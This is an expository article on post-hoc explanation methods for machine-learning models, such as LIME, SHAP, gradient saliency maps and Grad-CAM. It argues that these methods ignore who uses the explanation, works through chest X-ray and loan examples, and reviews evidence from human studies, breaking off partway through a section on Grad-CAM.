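# Feature attribution, saliency maps and example-based explanations, and whether they serve the people who use them

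## What post-hoc explanations are and what it means for them to ignore the user

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a certain output. A separate program produces it after the model has been trained, without changing the model. Such explanations exist because many accurate models are too large for anyone to follow. In the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, Molnar notes that a single prediction by a neural network can take millions of multiplications, so nobody can trace by hand how the input became the output. The explanation is something smaller that accompanies the prediction, such as a list of numbers, a coloured overlay on a picture or a few other cases.

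Clinicians, fraud analysts, loan applicants and software engineers may all receive these explanations, but they need them for different purposes. Nearly every commonly used method computes the same explanation for all of them. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect and, if it is, whether to fix it with better explanations or simpler models.

### One X-ray and what could come with it

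A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Radiologists look for it on chest X-rays, and neural networks can too. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) used a network called AlbuNet, which was trained on X-rays where radiologists had marked the affected regions. Suppose a classifier like this (a model that sorts inputs into categories) labels a patient's X-ray "pneumothorax". The radiologist on duty would like to know why.

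LIME and SHAP, which score features by changing the input, would typically divide the X-ray into patches and give each a number. A patch at the top of the left lung might get a large positive score, meaning it pushed the classifier towards the label, and a patch near the heart a small negative one. Saliency maps and Grad-CAM, which score parts of an image from inside the network, would give the radiologist a heatmap laid over the X-ray, brightest where the image counted most towards the label. Both the patch scores and the heatmap are feature attributions, because they assign each part of the input a share in the classifier's output. A saliency map is an attribution drawn over the image.

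An explanation by example might show the radiologist the most similar X-ray that the classifier also labelled as a collapsed lung, or the training images that most influenced the prediction, as estimated by influence functions. Folke and colleagues showed four training cases for each patient: a correct detection, a correct all-clear, a false alarm and a miss. Another kind, the counterfactual example, is an altered version of the patient's own X-ray that the classifier would have labelled healthy.

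All of these describe the classifier, not the patient, so a heatmap can accurately explain how the classifier reached a wrong diagnosis. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that the word "explanation" invites confusion about this because it refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

### Distinctions that recur

Instead of explaining a model afterwards, one can train an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its computation. Rudin's example is a model of three rules that uses only a person's age and number of past crimes to predict whether they will be arrested again. A judge can read the rules and work out the output, so no separate explanation is needed. The two approaches can overlap. For example, Molnar notes that multiplying each feature in a linear regression by its coefficient and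 subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, which SHAP computes for complicated models.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the label on a patient's X-ray, while a global explanation concerns the model's overall behaviour, such as which features matter across a hospital's whole archive. Most of the methods named so far are local. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that people need local explanations to justify a specific decision and global ones to detect bias or gain scientific understanding. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) similarly assigns global methods to a model's developers and validators, and local methods to the people who operate it or are affected by its decisions. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.)

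Finally, some methods only query the model, while others use its internals. A querying method changes the input, records how the output changes and summarises the results, so it works equally well when the model's internals are hidden. Other methods need the network's activations (the intermediate values it computes) or its gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Methods that retrieve examples usually also need the training data.

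### A function with no place for the user

The last distinction leads to a compact statement of what these methods have in common. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, write an explanation as

e(x, M), where M ⊆ {f, A, T}.

Here x is the input, f is the model as something one can query, A is its activations and T is its training set. LIME and SHAP need only f, saliency maps need f and A, and example-based methods may draw on all of f, A and T. Many attributions need one more ingredient, a baseline x₀, which is the reference input or set of inputs against which they compare the actual one. For the X-ray this could be a blank image or a collection of healthy lungs. With the baseline written out, a typical method computes

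explanation = E(f, x, x₀, T),

though few methods use all four arguments. None of the four describes who will read the result, what that person knows already or what they must decide. This is what it means for a method to be user-agnostic: hold the model, the input and the reference data fixed, and the explanation stays the same whoever receives it. A method designed around the user would need at least one further argument, say u for the person or d for the decision.

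LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is an example of this. The algorithm requires the classifier, a number of samples, the input and a simplified version of it, a measure of similarity, and a maximum length K for the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin state that interpretability depends on the audience and that K could in principle be as large as the user can handle, but they kept K constant in their experiments and left other values to future work.

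Designers of user-agnostic explanations do choose lengths, colours and units with some reader in mind, but they choose once, before any particular person has a case on the screen. *Saliency Cards* (2022), a framework for documenting saliency methods, argues that one set of such choices is unlikely to suit every user, context and task, because users differ so much in expertise and needs. Folke and colleagues come closer to making the user an input to the explanation. Their method, Bayesian Teaching, selects the examples from which a simulated learner would infer the classifier's label. However, the learner in their study had the same architecture as the classifier, and nothing about an individual radiologist affected which X-rays that radiologist saw.

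Post-hoc explanations also leave out the end task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines an explanation as a function of the input features and the prediction. It defines the decision separately, as a set of available actions, the possible states of the world, a prior probability for each state and a utility function that scores each action in each state. In the paper's medical example, a physician has a chest X-ray, a risk score and an explanation, and must decide whether to order an invasive biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient scores 0, and no biopsy scores some constant ε in between. A physician who worries more about needless biopsies will have a higher ε than one who worries more about missed disease. The explanation function gives both of them the same output, even though they will want to order the biopsy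 at different levels of risk.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation cannot raise the expected score of an ideally rational agent who already has the features and the prediction and knows how they relate to the true state. This is because the explanation is a function of things the agent already has. Real people can still benefit, since they do not extract everything that an X-ray contains. The value of an explanation then depends on what a given person would otherwise have missed, but a user-agnostic method has no input for this information.

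### The radiologist and the engineer

A radiologist and an engineer may look at the same classifier output to make different decisions. The radiologist must decide whether the patient needs treatment, possibly within minutes. The engineer must decide whether to retrain the classifier before it goes to more hospitals, and can take a week to do so. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesise that the kind of explanation a person needs depends partly on their available time and expertise.

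A documented fault in classifiers for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, shows why the difference matters. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and only 0.77 for those without. The overall figure hid this weakness because 80% of the positive test cases had a drain. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign, so the classifier did worst on the patients in most danger.

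Suppose the heatmap for one patient is brightest over a drain. The radiologist can infer that the label may rest on the drain, which was already plain to see, but still has to work out whether the lung needs further treatment. For the engineer, the heatmap is only one case. The decision to retrain depends on how often the classifier relies on drains and how badly it performs without them, and measuring that takes many images sorted by whether a drain is present. Both receive the same explanation, E(f, x, x₀, T), and it settles neither decision. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the fault without any explanation method, when a radiologist reviewed the classifier's errors and noticed how many of the missed cases had no drain.

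Newer models may share the problem, though the evidence is weaker. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a medical model that learns from images and text together. Its AUC was only slightly higher with drains (0.840) than without (0.812), and some of the drain labels used in the comparison were wrong.

### Model-agnostic is not user-agnostic

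Readers often confuse the terms "model-agnostic" and "user-agnostic". A model-agnostic method works on any model because it only queries the model and doesn't use its internals. A user-agnostic method doesn't take into account who will use the explanation. LIME is both. Grad-CAM is user-agnostic but not model-agnostic, since it needs the internals of a particular kind of network. A method could in principle work on every model and also take the user's decision as an input.

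Advocates of model-agnostic methods recommended them partly for the sake of users. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that separating the explanation from the model lets a practitioner change the explanation's form to suit the reader without changing the model. It cites one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050. However, the practitioner has to adapt the explanation by hand and has to know which kind of user will read it.

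### How researchers test explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the tests into three levels, and most later work uses their scheme:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real experts on the real task, e.g. radiologists who diagnose patients with the explanation in front of them.
- Human-grounded evaluation puts people, often laypeople, on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one.
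- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A formula scores the explanation for some property, such as its brevity or its faithfulness, i.e. how accurately it reflects what drives the model's output.

Evaluations further down the list cost less but give weaker evidence that an explanation helps anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend computed scores mainly where experiments with people have already validated the property in question. But few papers report studies with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched for papers with keywords on explainability and found 18,254, of which 128, or 0.7%, reported a human study. A keyword search will miss some studies, but hardly enough to change the conclusion. Folke and colleagues suggest that human studies are rare because computer scientists have done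 most of the work, and have done it for other computer scientists.

The most important human-grounded test for what follows is forward simulation, in which participants see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Folke and colleagues ran such a test with seven radiology residents and a medical student, who predicted the classifier's diagnosis correctly on an average of 6 out of 8 X-rays, compared with the 4 expected from guessing. The result is weaker than it looks because the heatmap on each X-ray was the network's own map of likely pneumothorax locations, which nearly reveals the diagnosis, and because no one made predictions without an explanation for comparison.

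A person can also do well at forward simulation and still make bad decisions, because knowing what a model will output is different from knowing when to believe it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting it when it is right. Medical researchers often call over-reliance automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures do not carry over directly to a hospital, but they show how much over-reliance an explanation would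 have to counteract to help a radiologist catch the classifier's mistakes.

Some researchers would judge explanations by properties that do not depend on the user. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking these properties by computation before paying for a study with people. Other researchers would design each explanation for a particular user and task, arguing, as *Explanation Navigator* (2026) does, that different information needs require different methods and no one explanation is likely to be preferable everywhere. Rudin would give up post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead.

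## LIME and SHAP, which score features by changing the input

LIME and SHAP both switch off parts of an input and turn the resulting changes in the model's output into one score per feature. They can give different scores for the same model and input because they average these changes differently. Both also depend on settings that a programmer must choose before anyone sees an explanation.

### How LIME produces a score

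LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) first describes the input using features a person can recognise, which may differ from those the model uses. For a text, these interpretable features are usually words. For an image, they are segments (also called superpixels), which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. Each feature is recorded as 1 if present and 0 if removed, so an intact X-ray divided into 50 segments becomes a row of 50 ones.

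LIME then makes thousands of altered copies of the input by setting random switches to zero, each of which deletes a word or greys out a segment. It runs the model on every copy and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the switches, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g),

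where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here x is the input, ξ(x) is its explanation and f is the model, whose output is typically the probability of one class. G is a family of simple models, such as all linear ones, and g is a member of G. The loss L measures how badly g imitates f near x. It adds up the squared differences between f(z) and g(z′) over all altered copies z, where z′ is the row of switches for that copy. Each squared difference is weighted by π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from x and σ, the kernel width, determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

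The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. For linear explanations, it is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise. Searching every set of K features would take too long, so LIME selects K features with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

An explanation of this kind can only reveal the influence of features that the method can switch on or off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". Greying out segments of a photo will never show that the classifier relies on the tint of the whole picture.

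### The Shapley value and KernelSHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its scores from game theory. The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, divides a team's winnings among its members. Imagine that the members arrive one at a time in a random order, and credit each of them with the amount by which the winnings rise on their arrival. A member's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders. For a model, the members are the features and the winnings are the output. The formula is

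φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

F is the set of all features, S is a subset of F that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The second bracket is how much the output changes when feature i is added to S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering of all the features.

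Suppose a loan model looks at two things, income and credit history, and gives these outputs:

| Good income | Good credit history | Output |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.2 |
| yes | no | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 0.3 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 |

An applicant with both features gets 0.9. If income is added first, it raises the output by 0.3 (from 0.2 to 0.5), and if it is added second, by 0.6 (from 0.3 to 0.9). Its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Credit history adds 0.1 or 0.4, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.70, the difference between the output with both features (0.9) and with neither (0.2). This property is called completeness, and the Shapley value is the only score that satisfies it along with a few other formal conditions.

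The calculation needs the output for every combination of features. Two features have four combinations, but 20 have more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about that number. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a way round this called KernelSHAP, which samples some of the combinations and then runs a regression as LIME does. They proved that LIME's regression yields the Shapley values if one drops the penalty Ω and gives each combination z′ of M features the weight

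π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ].

Here |z′| is the number of features switched on, and C(M, |z′|) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite when all the features are on or all are off, which forces the linear model to match the real one exactly in those two cases. Among the other combinations, the weight is largest when nearly all or nearly none of the features are on. With ten features, a combination with one feature on gets 70 times the weight of a combination with five. LIME's weights, by contrast, fall as more features are switched off.

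In the loan example, the infinite weights fix the starting point at 0.2 and require the two scores to add up to 0.7. The other two outputs, 0.5 and 0.3, have equal weight. Subtracting the starting point from each gives 0.3 for income and 0.1 for credit history, which together fall 0.3 short of the required total. Least squares splits the shortfall evenly, again giving scores of 0.45 and 0.25.

### Why LIME scores the same applicant differently

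Now suppose LIME halves the weight for every feature that is off. The applicant's actual case gets a weight of 1, the two cases with one feature get ½ each, and the case with neither gets ¼. (The formula for π_x gives these weights when σ is about 1.2 and D is the ordinary straight-line distance between rows of switches.) If each combination appears equally often among the altered copies, the best linear fit is

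g = 0.067 + 0.50 · income + 0.30 · credit history.

So income gets a score of 0.50 instead of 0.45, and credit history gets 0.30 instead of 0.25. The two scores add up to 0.80, but the model's output rose by only 0.70.

The methods disagree because the features interact. Income alone adds 0.3 and credit history alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.7. A linear model can't reproduce all four outputs, and the weight each method gives to each input determines where the errors fall. KernelSHAP allows no error when both features are present or both are absent. LIME's largest error is for the applicant with neither feature, who least resembles the real applicant. Its fit gives 0.067 there, while the model gives 0.2.

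Both methods average the same two numbers for income, 0.3 and 0.6. The Shapley value counts them equally. LIME gives two-thirds of the weight to 0.6, the effect of income for someone who, like this applicant, has a good credit history. Both scores are valid, but the Shapley value is income's share of the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9, while LIME's score describes how the model behaves close to this applicant. A loan officer who sees only "income: 0.50" or "income: 0.45" can't tell which of these the number measures.

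Without the interaction, the two methods would agree here. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved a related result for LIME's default version for tabular data. When the model is linear, LIME's scores are proportional to the model's coefficients, apart from sampling noise, and features the model ignores get a score of zero. This is reassuring, but people mostly use LIME on models that are far from linear.

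### What people did with the explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with people in three experiments. Two of them used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% on a new set of 1,638 web pages about the two subjects. The classifier had learned incidental features of the newsgroups, such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts; 99% of those posts were about atheism. After removing many such words, the researchers trained a second version, which scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone who chose by the usual test accuracy would therefore have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

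The participants in the first experiment were workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk with no expertise in machine learning, 100 in each condition. They saw six posts with a six-word explanation from each classifier and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. They did well in every condition, and best when LIME produced the explanations and a companion algorithm, SP-LIME, chose posts that together covered many important words. However, the experiment compared LIME with a simpler explanation method. It didn't measure how much having any explanation helped, because no group judged the classifiers from the posts alone.

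The next experiment asked similar workers to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at ten posts with explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, which gave ten new versions. Five more people then marked words for each version, and five more did the same for each of the resulting 50, giving 250 classifiers after three rounds. Accuracy on the web pages improved, and the three rounds behind each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of human work in total. People largely agreed on what to delete. At least half of the participants chose 174 of the roughly 200 words removed with SP-LIME's help.

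In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier labelled an animal a wolf whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. Participants saw ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. They said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered again.

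| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but some of it may come from seeing the pictures a second time, since no group took a second look without explanations. All 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, because the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations. They knew that a classifier can be right for a bad reason and what a highlighted patch of snow would imply. A clinician or a loan officer might draw no conclusion from the same patch.

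All three experiments also had participants judge or repair a classifier, as an engineer would, rather than make decisions about individual cases, as a radiologist would.

Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP and other attribution methods with how people assign credit. In one part of the study, 52 people read about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and earned $5 between them because the best score was 5. The participants then divided the credit. Shapley values would give the men $3, $2 and $0. In another part, 30 people assigned credit for a sickness score to two symptoms. In both, people's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with the alternatives, which included LIME. This is evidence that Shapley values match how people share out credit in small, fully described problems, but not that the values help anyone understand a model they can't see into.

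### Settings that the user never sees

The loan example did not define what it means for income to be "off". Most models need a value for every feature, so KernelSHAP replaces the features that are off with values from a set of background cases and averages the outputs. These background cases are the baseline, and changing them changes the scores. Suppose the reference applicant has a good income and a poor credit history. The starting output is then 0.5, and income adds nothing because the reference applicant already has a good income. Although the model and the applicant being scored are the same as before, the Shapley values become 0 for income and 0.4 for credit history. Sarpong and Commey make this point with a model that multiplies two inputs. The inputs get equal scores with one baseline, but another baseline gives the whole score to one of them.

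Filling in values also creates odd cases when features are related, such as an applicant with a retired person's income and a teenager's age. One can instead fill in only values that fit the features still present. The two approaches generally give different Shapley values when features are related.

Kernel width affects the scores in a similar way. If LIME cut the weight to a tenth for each missing feature, instead of a half, the loan applicant's scores would be 0.57 and 0.37. If all four cases counted equally, the scores would be 0.45 and 0.25, the same as the Shapley values, though the two methods generally differ in this case when there are three or more features. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reports that when the kernel is very wide, an image segment's score is proportional to the difference between the average output with that segment on and the overall average. Garreau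 and von Luxburg found that some widths reduce a feature's score to zero. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that choosing a neighbourhood and a width is especially hard when there are many features.

For tabular data, LIME's software by default divides each numerical feature into four bins and scores the bin, not the exact value. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the explanation then depends only on which bins the input falls into. An applicant's explanation could therefore stay the same after a raise that keeps their income in one bin, but change completely after a slight raise that crosses into the next.

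For images, the programmer must choose how to divide the picture into segments. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested many combinations of components from image explanation methods. They found that the segmentation method significantly affected a computed quality score, while the attribution formula, which researchers usually focus on, had little effect.

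Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, show that a poor choice of segments can hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. They used LIME to explain a classifier that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. Many of the documents carry identification codes that give away the type, and classifiers are known to use these codes as a shortcut. When the segments followed the boxes of text on the page, the code was the most important segment in 15 of the 60 documents checked. With a standard segmentation method for photographs, the code was among the top five segments in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. An engineer who saw only the second set of explanations would probably have missed the shortcut. A thin chest drain on an X-ray could be missed for the same reason if each segment contained a little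 of the tube and a lot of lung.

### Different explanations from the same settings

Even with every setting fixed, LIME can give a different explanation each time it runs, because it draws its altered copies at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) was an early warning about this uncertainty. How serious it is depends on how many copies LIME draws and how many features it scores.

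In Telnoff and colleagues' study, the average rank correlation between repeated runs (1 means the same order every time) was 0.43 with Quickshift, a common segmentation method for photographs, and 0.93 with text boxes. Quickshift breaks a page into many small fragments, which leaves many more scores to estimate from the same number of copies. When the researchers kept the text boxes but added a fine grid over the rest of the page, the number of segments rose and the correlation fell to 0.62.

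Variation was lower in *Inpainting Insights* (2026), which reports ten runs of LIME on each of 100 images, with the segments held constant. Mean agreement on the ranking of the ten segments with the largest average scores was 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise has the least effect on these segments.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared both methods on a model that uses US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Over repeated runs on 120 people, LIME's explanations varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as KernelSHAP's. Yet for the typical person, the three most important features were the same every time with either method. This suggests that users can often rely on which features LIME ranks highest, even when they should not read much into the exact scores.

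KernelSHAP's scores varied less from run to run but changed more when the data changed. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three wide age bands and ran the same model. The model's prediction changed for only 5.8% of people, but the typical change in KernelSHAP's score for age was 59 times as large as the change from running it again, and amounted to about 5% of the total attribution. Some change is appropriate because the model received different ages, but someone who checked only that the predictions had barely changed would not have expected it. The top three features again stayed the same.

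Better algorithms can remove some of this instability. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, computes Shapley values exactly, so repeated runs agree. But users still have to choose between two definitions of "off", which give different scores when features are correlated.

### The variants of LIME

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, review 48 variants of LIME and sort the problems these variants address into five kinds. An explanation may be insufficiently local, imitate the model poorly, be hard to interpret, be unstable or take too long to compute. Twenty of the variants aim at least partly to improve stability. Knab and colleagues observe that instability is particularly confusing for users, who can't tell whether it comes from the model or the explanation method.

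Most fixes for LIME target one of the settings above. S-LIME estimates how many altered copies a stable explanation needs, and OptiLIME chooses the kernel width automatically. DLIME replaces the random copies with similar cases from the training data. BayLIME adds prior knowledge to the regression so that the result depends less on the sample, and DSEG-LIME divides images using a modern segmentation model.

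It is hard to say which of these works best, because Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the variants, and many papers compare their version only with the original LIME. More stable explanations also aren't necessarily more accurate. In Telnoff and colleagues' study, a plain four-by-four grid produced the most consistent explanations, at 0.98, but did worse than the text boxes at identifying the regions that drove the classifier's output.

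Few of the variants address users' needs. DSEG-LIME lets users choose between coarse and fine segments, and ExplainExplore and ExpLIMEable provide dashboards where they can adjust the settings and see how the explanation changes. These controls reveal choices that are otherwise hidden, but they mainly help people who already understand settings such as kernel width. A busy loan officer would still need someone else to choose the settings.

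## Saliency maps and Grad-CAM, which score parts of an image from inside the network

LIME and SHAP have to query the model many times. With access to a neural network's internals, a program can score every pixel at once using gradients, which measure how much a class's score changes when a pixel, or a value deeper in the network, changes slightly. Saliency methods differ mainly in where they take the gradient and how they process it before drawing the picture.

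### The plain gradient map

An image classifier computes a raw score for every class and usually converts the scores into probabilities at the end. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank an image's pixels by their influence on one class's score. In a linear model this would be easy, because each pixel has a fixed weight. A deep network is not linear, but near any particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

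S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

Here S_c is the raw score for class c, b is a constant, and w holds one gradient for each pixel value. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the network, computes all of these gradients in a single backward pass. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue) and so three gradients, of which Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute size:

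M_ij = max over colours of |w_ij,colour|.

Taking the absolute value discards the sign. If brightening one pixel would raise the score for "pneumothorax" and brightening another would lower it by the same amount, the two pixels look the same on the map.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the brightest pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in an international contest. Their method failed on 46.4% of the images, compared with 29.9% for the winner. This was respectable for a network trained only on image labels, without any boxes. However, they had to extend the bright areas to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

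### Noise, and averaging over noisy copies

Plain gradient maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered across the image for no visible reason. The network might rely on those pixels, but *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the speckles may instead reflect local fluctuations in the gradient that have nothing to do with what the image shows. Smilkov and colleagues moved in tiny steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified the image correctly at every step, yet the gradients for a single pixel changed sharply.

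Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting maps:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²).

The noise level σ worked best at 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, and the maps changed little after 50 copies.

"Best" here means best-looking. Nobody knows what the correct map for a deep network looks like, so Smilkov and colleagues inspected maps for 200 random images and checked whether the highlights stayed on the object. This is a doubtful standard for a method that might have to expose a shortcut. If a classifier relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, an accurate map should highlight the drain, but a viewer who expects highlights on the lung would prefer a less accurate map. *AdaptGrad* (2024) also finds that SmoothGrad introduces noise because some of the copies contain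 pixel values outside the valid range.

Someone must also decide how to turn the numbers into colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map can come out almost black, so they recommend capping values at the 99th percentile. They found absolute values clearer for everyday photographs, but signed values informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Users don't see these choices, just as they don't see LIME's kernel width.

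### Saturation, and adding up gradients along a path

Averaging does little for the other weakness of gradients, which is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When x is 2, the input is responsible for the whole output, but the gradient is zero because a small change in x makes no difference. SmoothGrad would hardly help, since few noisy copies of 2 would fall below 1 at the usual noise levels. The same problem might occur with a classifier that already gives a large pneumothorax the maximum score. Making the dark area slightly lighter might not change the score, so the gradient map could leave the most important region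 blank.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dt.

F is the network's output and t runs from 0 to 1. For images the baseline is usually black, so the image gradually brightens along the path. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to the change in output from the baseline, which is the completeness property that Shapley values also have. A program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, and a user can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with that change.

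Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can still give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues take a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the input with value 1, because that input is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They defend Integrated Gradients by its formal properties, although Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

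The choice of baseline matters a great deal for X-rays. The formula multiplies by (x_i − x′_i), so with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same problem for maps that multiply gradients by pixel values, which never highlight a black ball on a white background even when the classifier correctly recognises it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so with a black baseline, a pneumothorax would score close to zero however much the classifier relied on it, and brighter tissue nearby would get most of the credit.

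Integrated Gradients keeps the sign of each score, which the original gradient map discards. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Lesions had positive scores at their edges and negative scores inside, so the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. A map of absolute values would have shown the edge and the interior in the same colour.

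### How Grad-CAM works

Grad-CAM takes gradients deep inside the network instead of at the pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each place. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and those in later layers respond to parts of objects. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its maps capture complex content and still preserve location, which the layers after it lose.

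The method first gives each feature map a weight for the class in question:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y_c/∂A^k_ij.

A^k_ij is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, y_c is the raw score for class c, and Z is the number of cells in the map. The weight α_k is thus the average gradient over the whole map, and is positive if stronger responses from that filter would tend to raise the score. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

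L_c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A^k ).

Finally, the program enlarges this grid to the size of the image, filling in intermediate values by interpolation, and overlays it as a heatmap.

Grad-CAM scores the image on a coarse grid. In VGG-16, for example, the grid has 14 × 14 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. The grid is then enlarged by interpolation, and *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) attributes the poor resolution of such maps to this step. Much of the shape of the smooth blobs on a heatmap comes from the enlargement, although they can look like careful outlines. Radiologists recognise many collapsed lungs by a hair-thin line at the lung's edge, and a single block could contain that line, a rib and part of a chest drain.

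Averaging the gradients can also make Grad-CAM highlight areas that have no effect on the class score. Suppose a feature map has four cells and the score depends only on the top left one, with a gradient of 2.4. The average is 0.6, and Grad-CAM applies this weight to all four cells. If the filter responds in the bottom right, Grad-CAM highlights that corner even though its gradient is zero.

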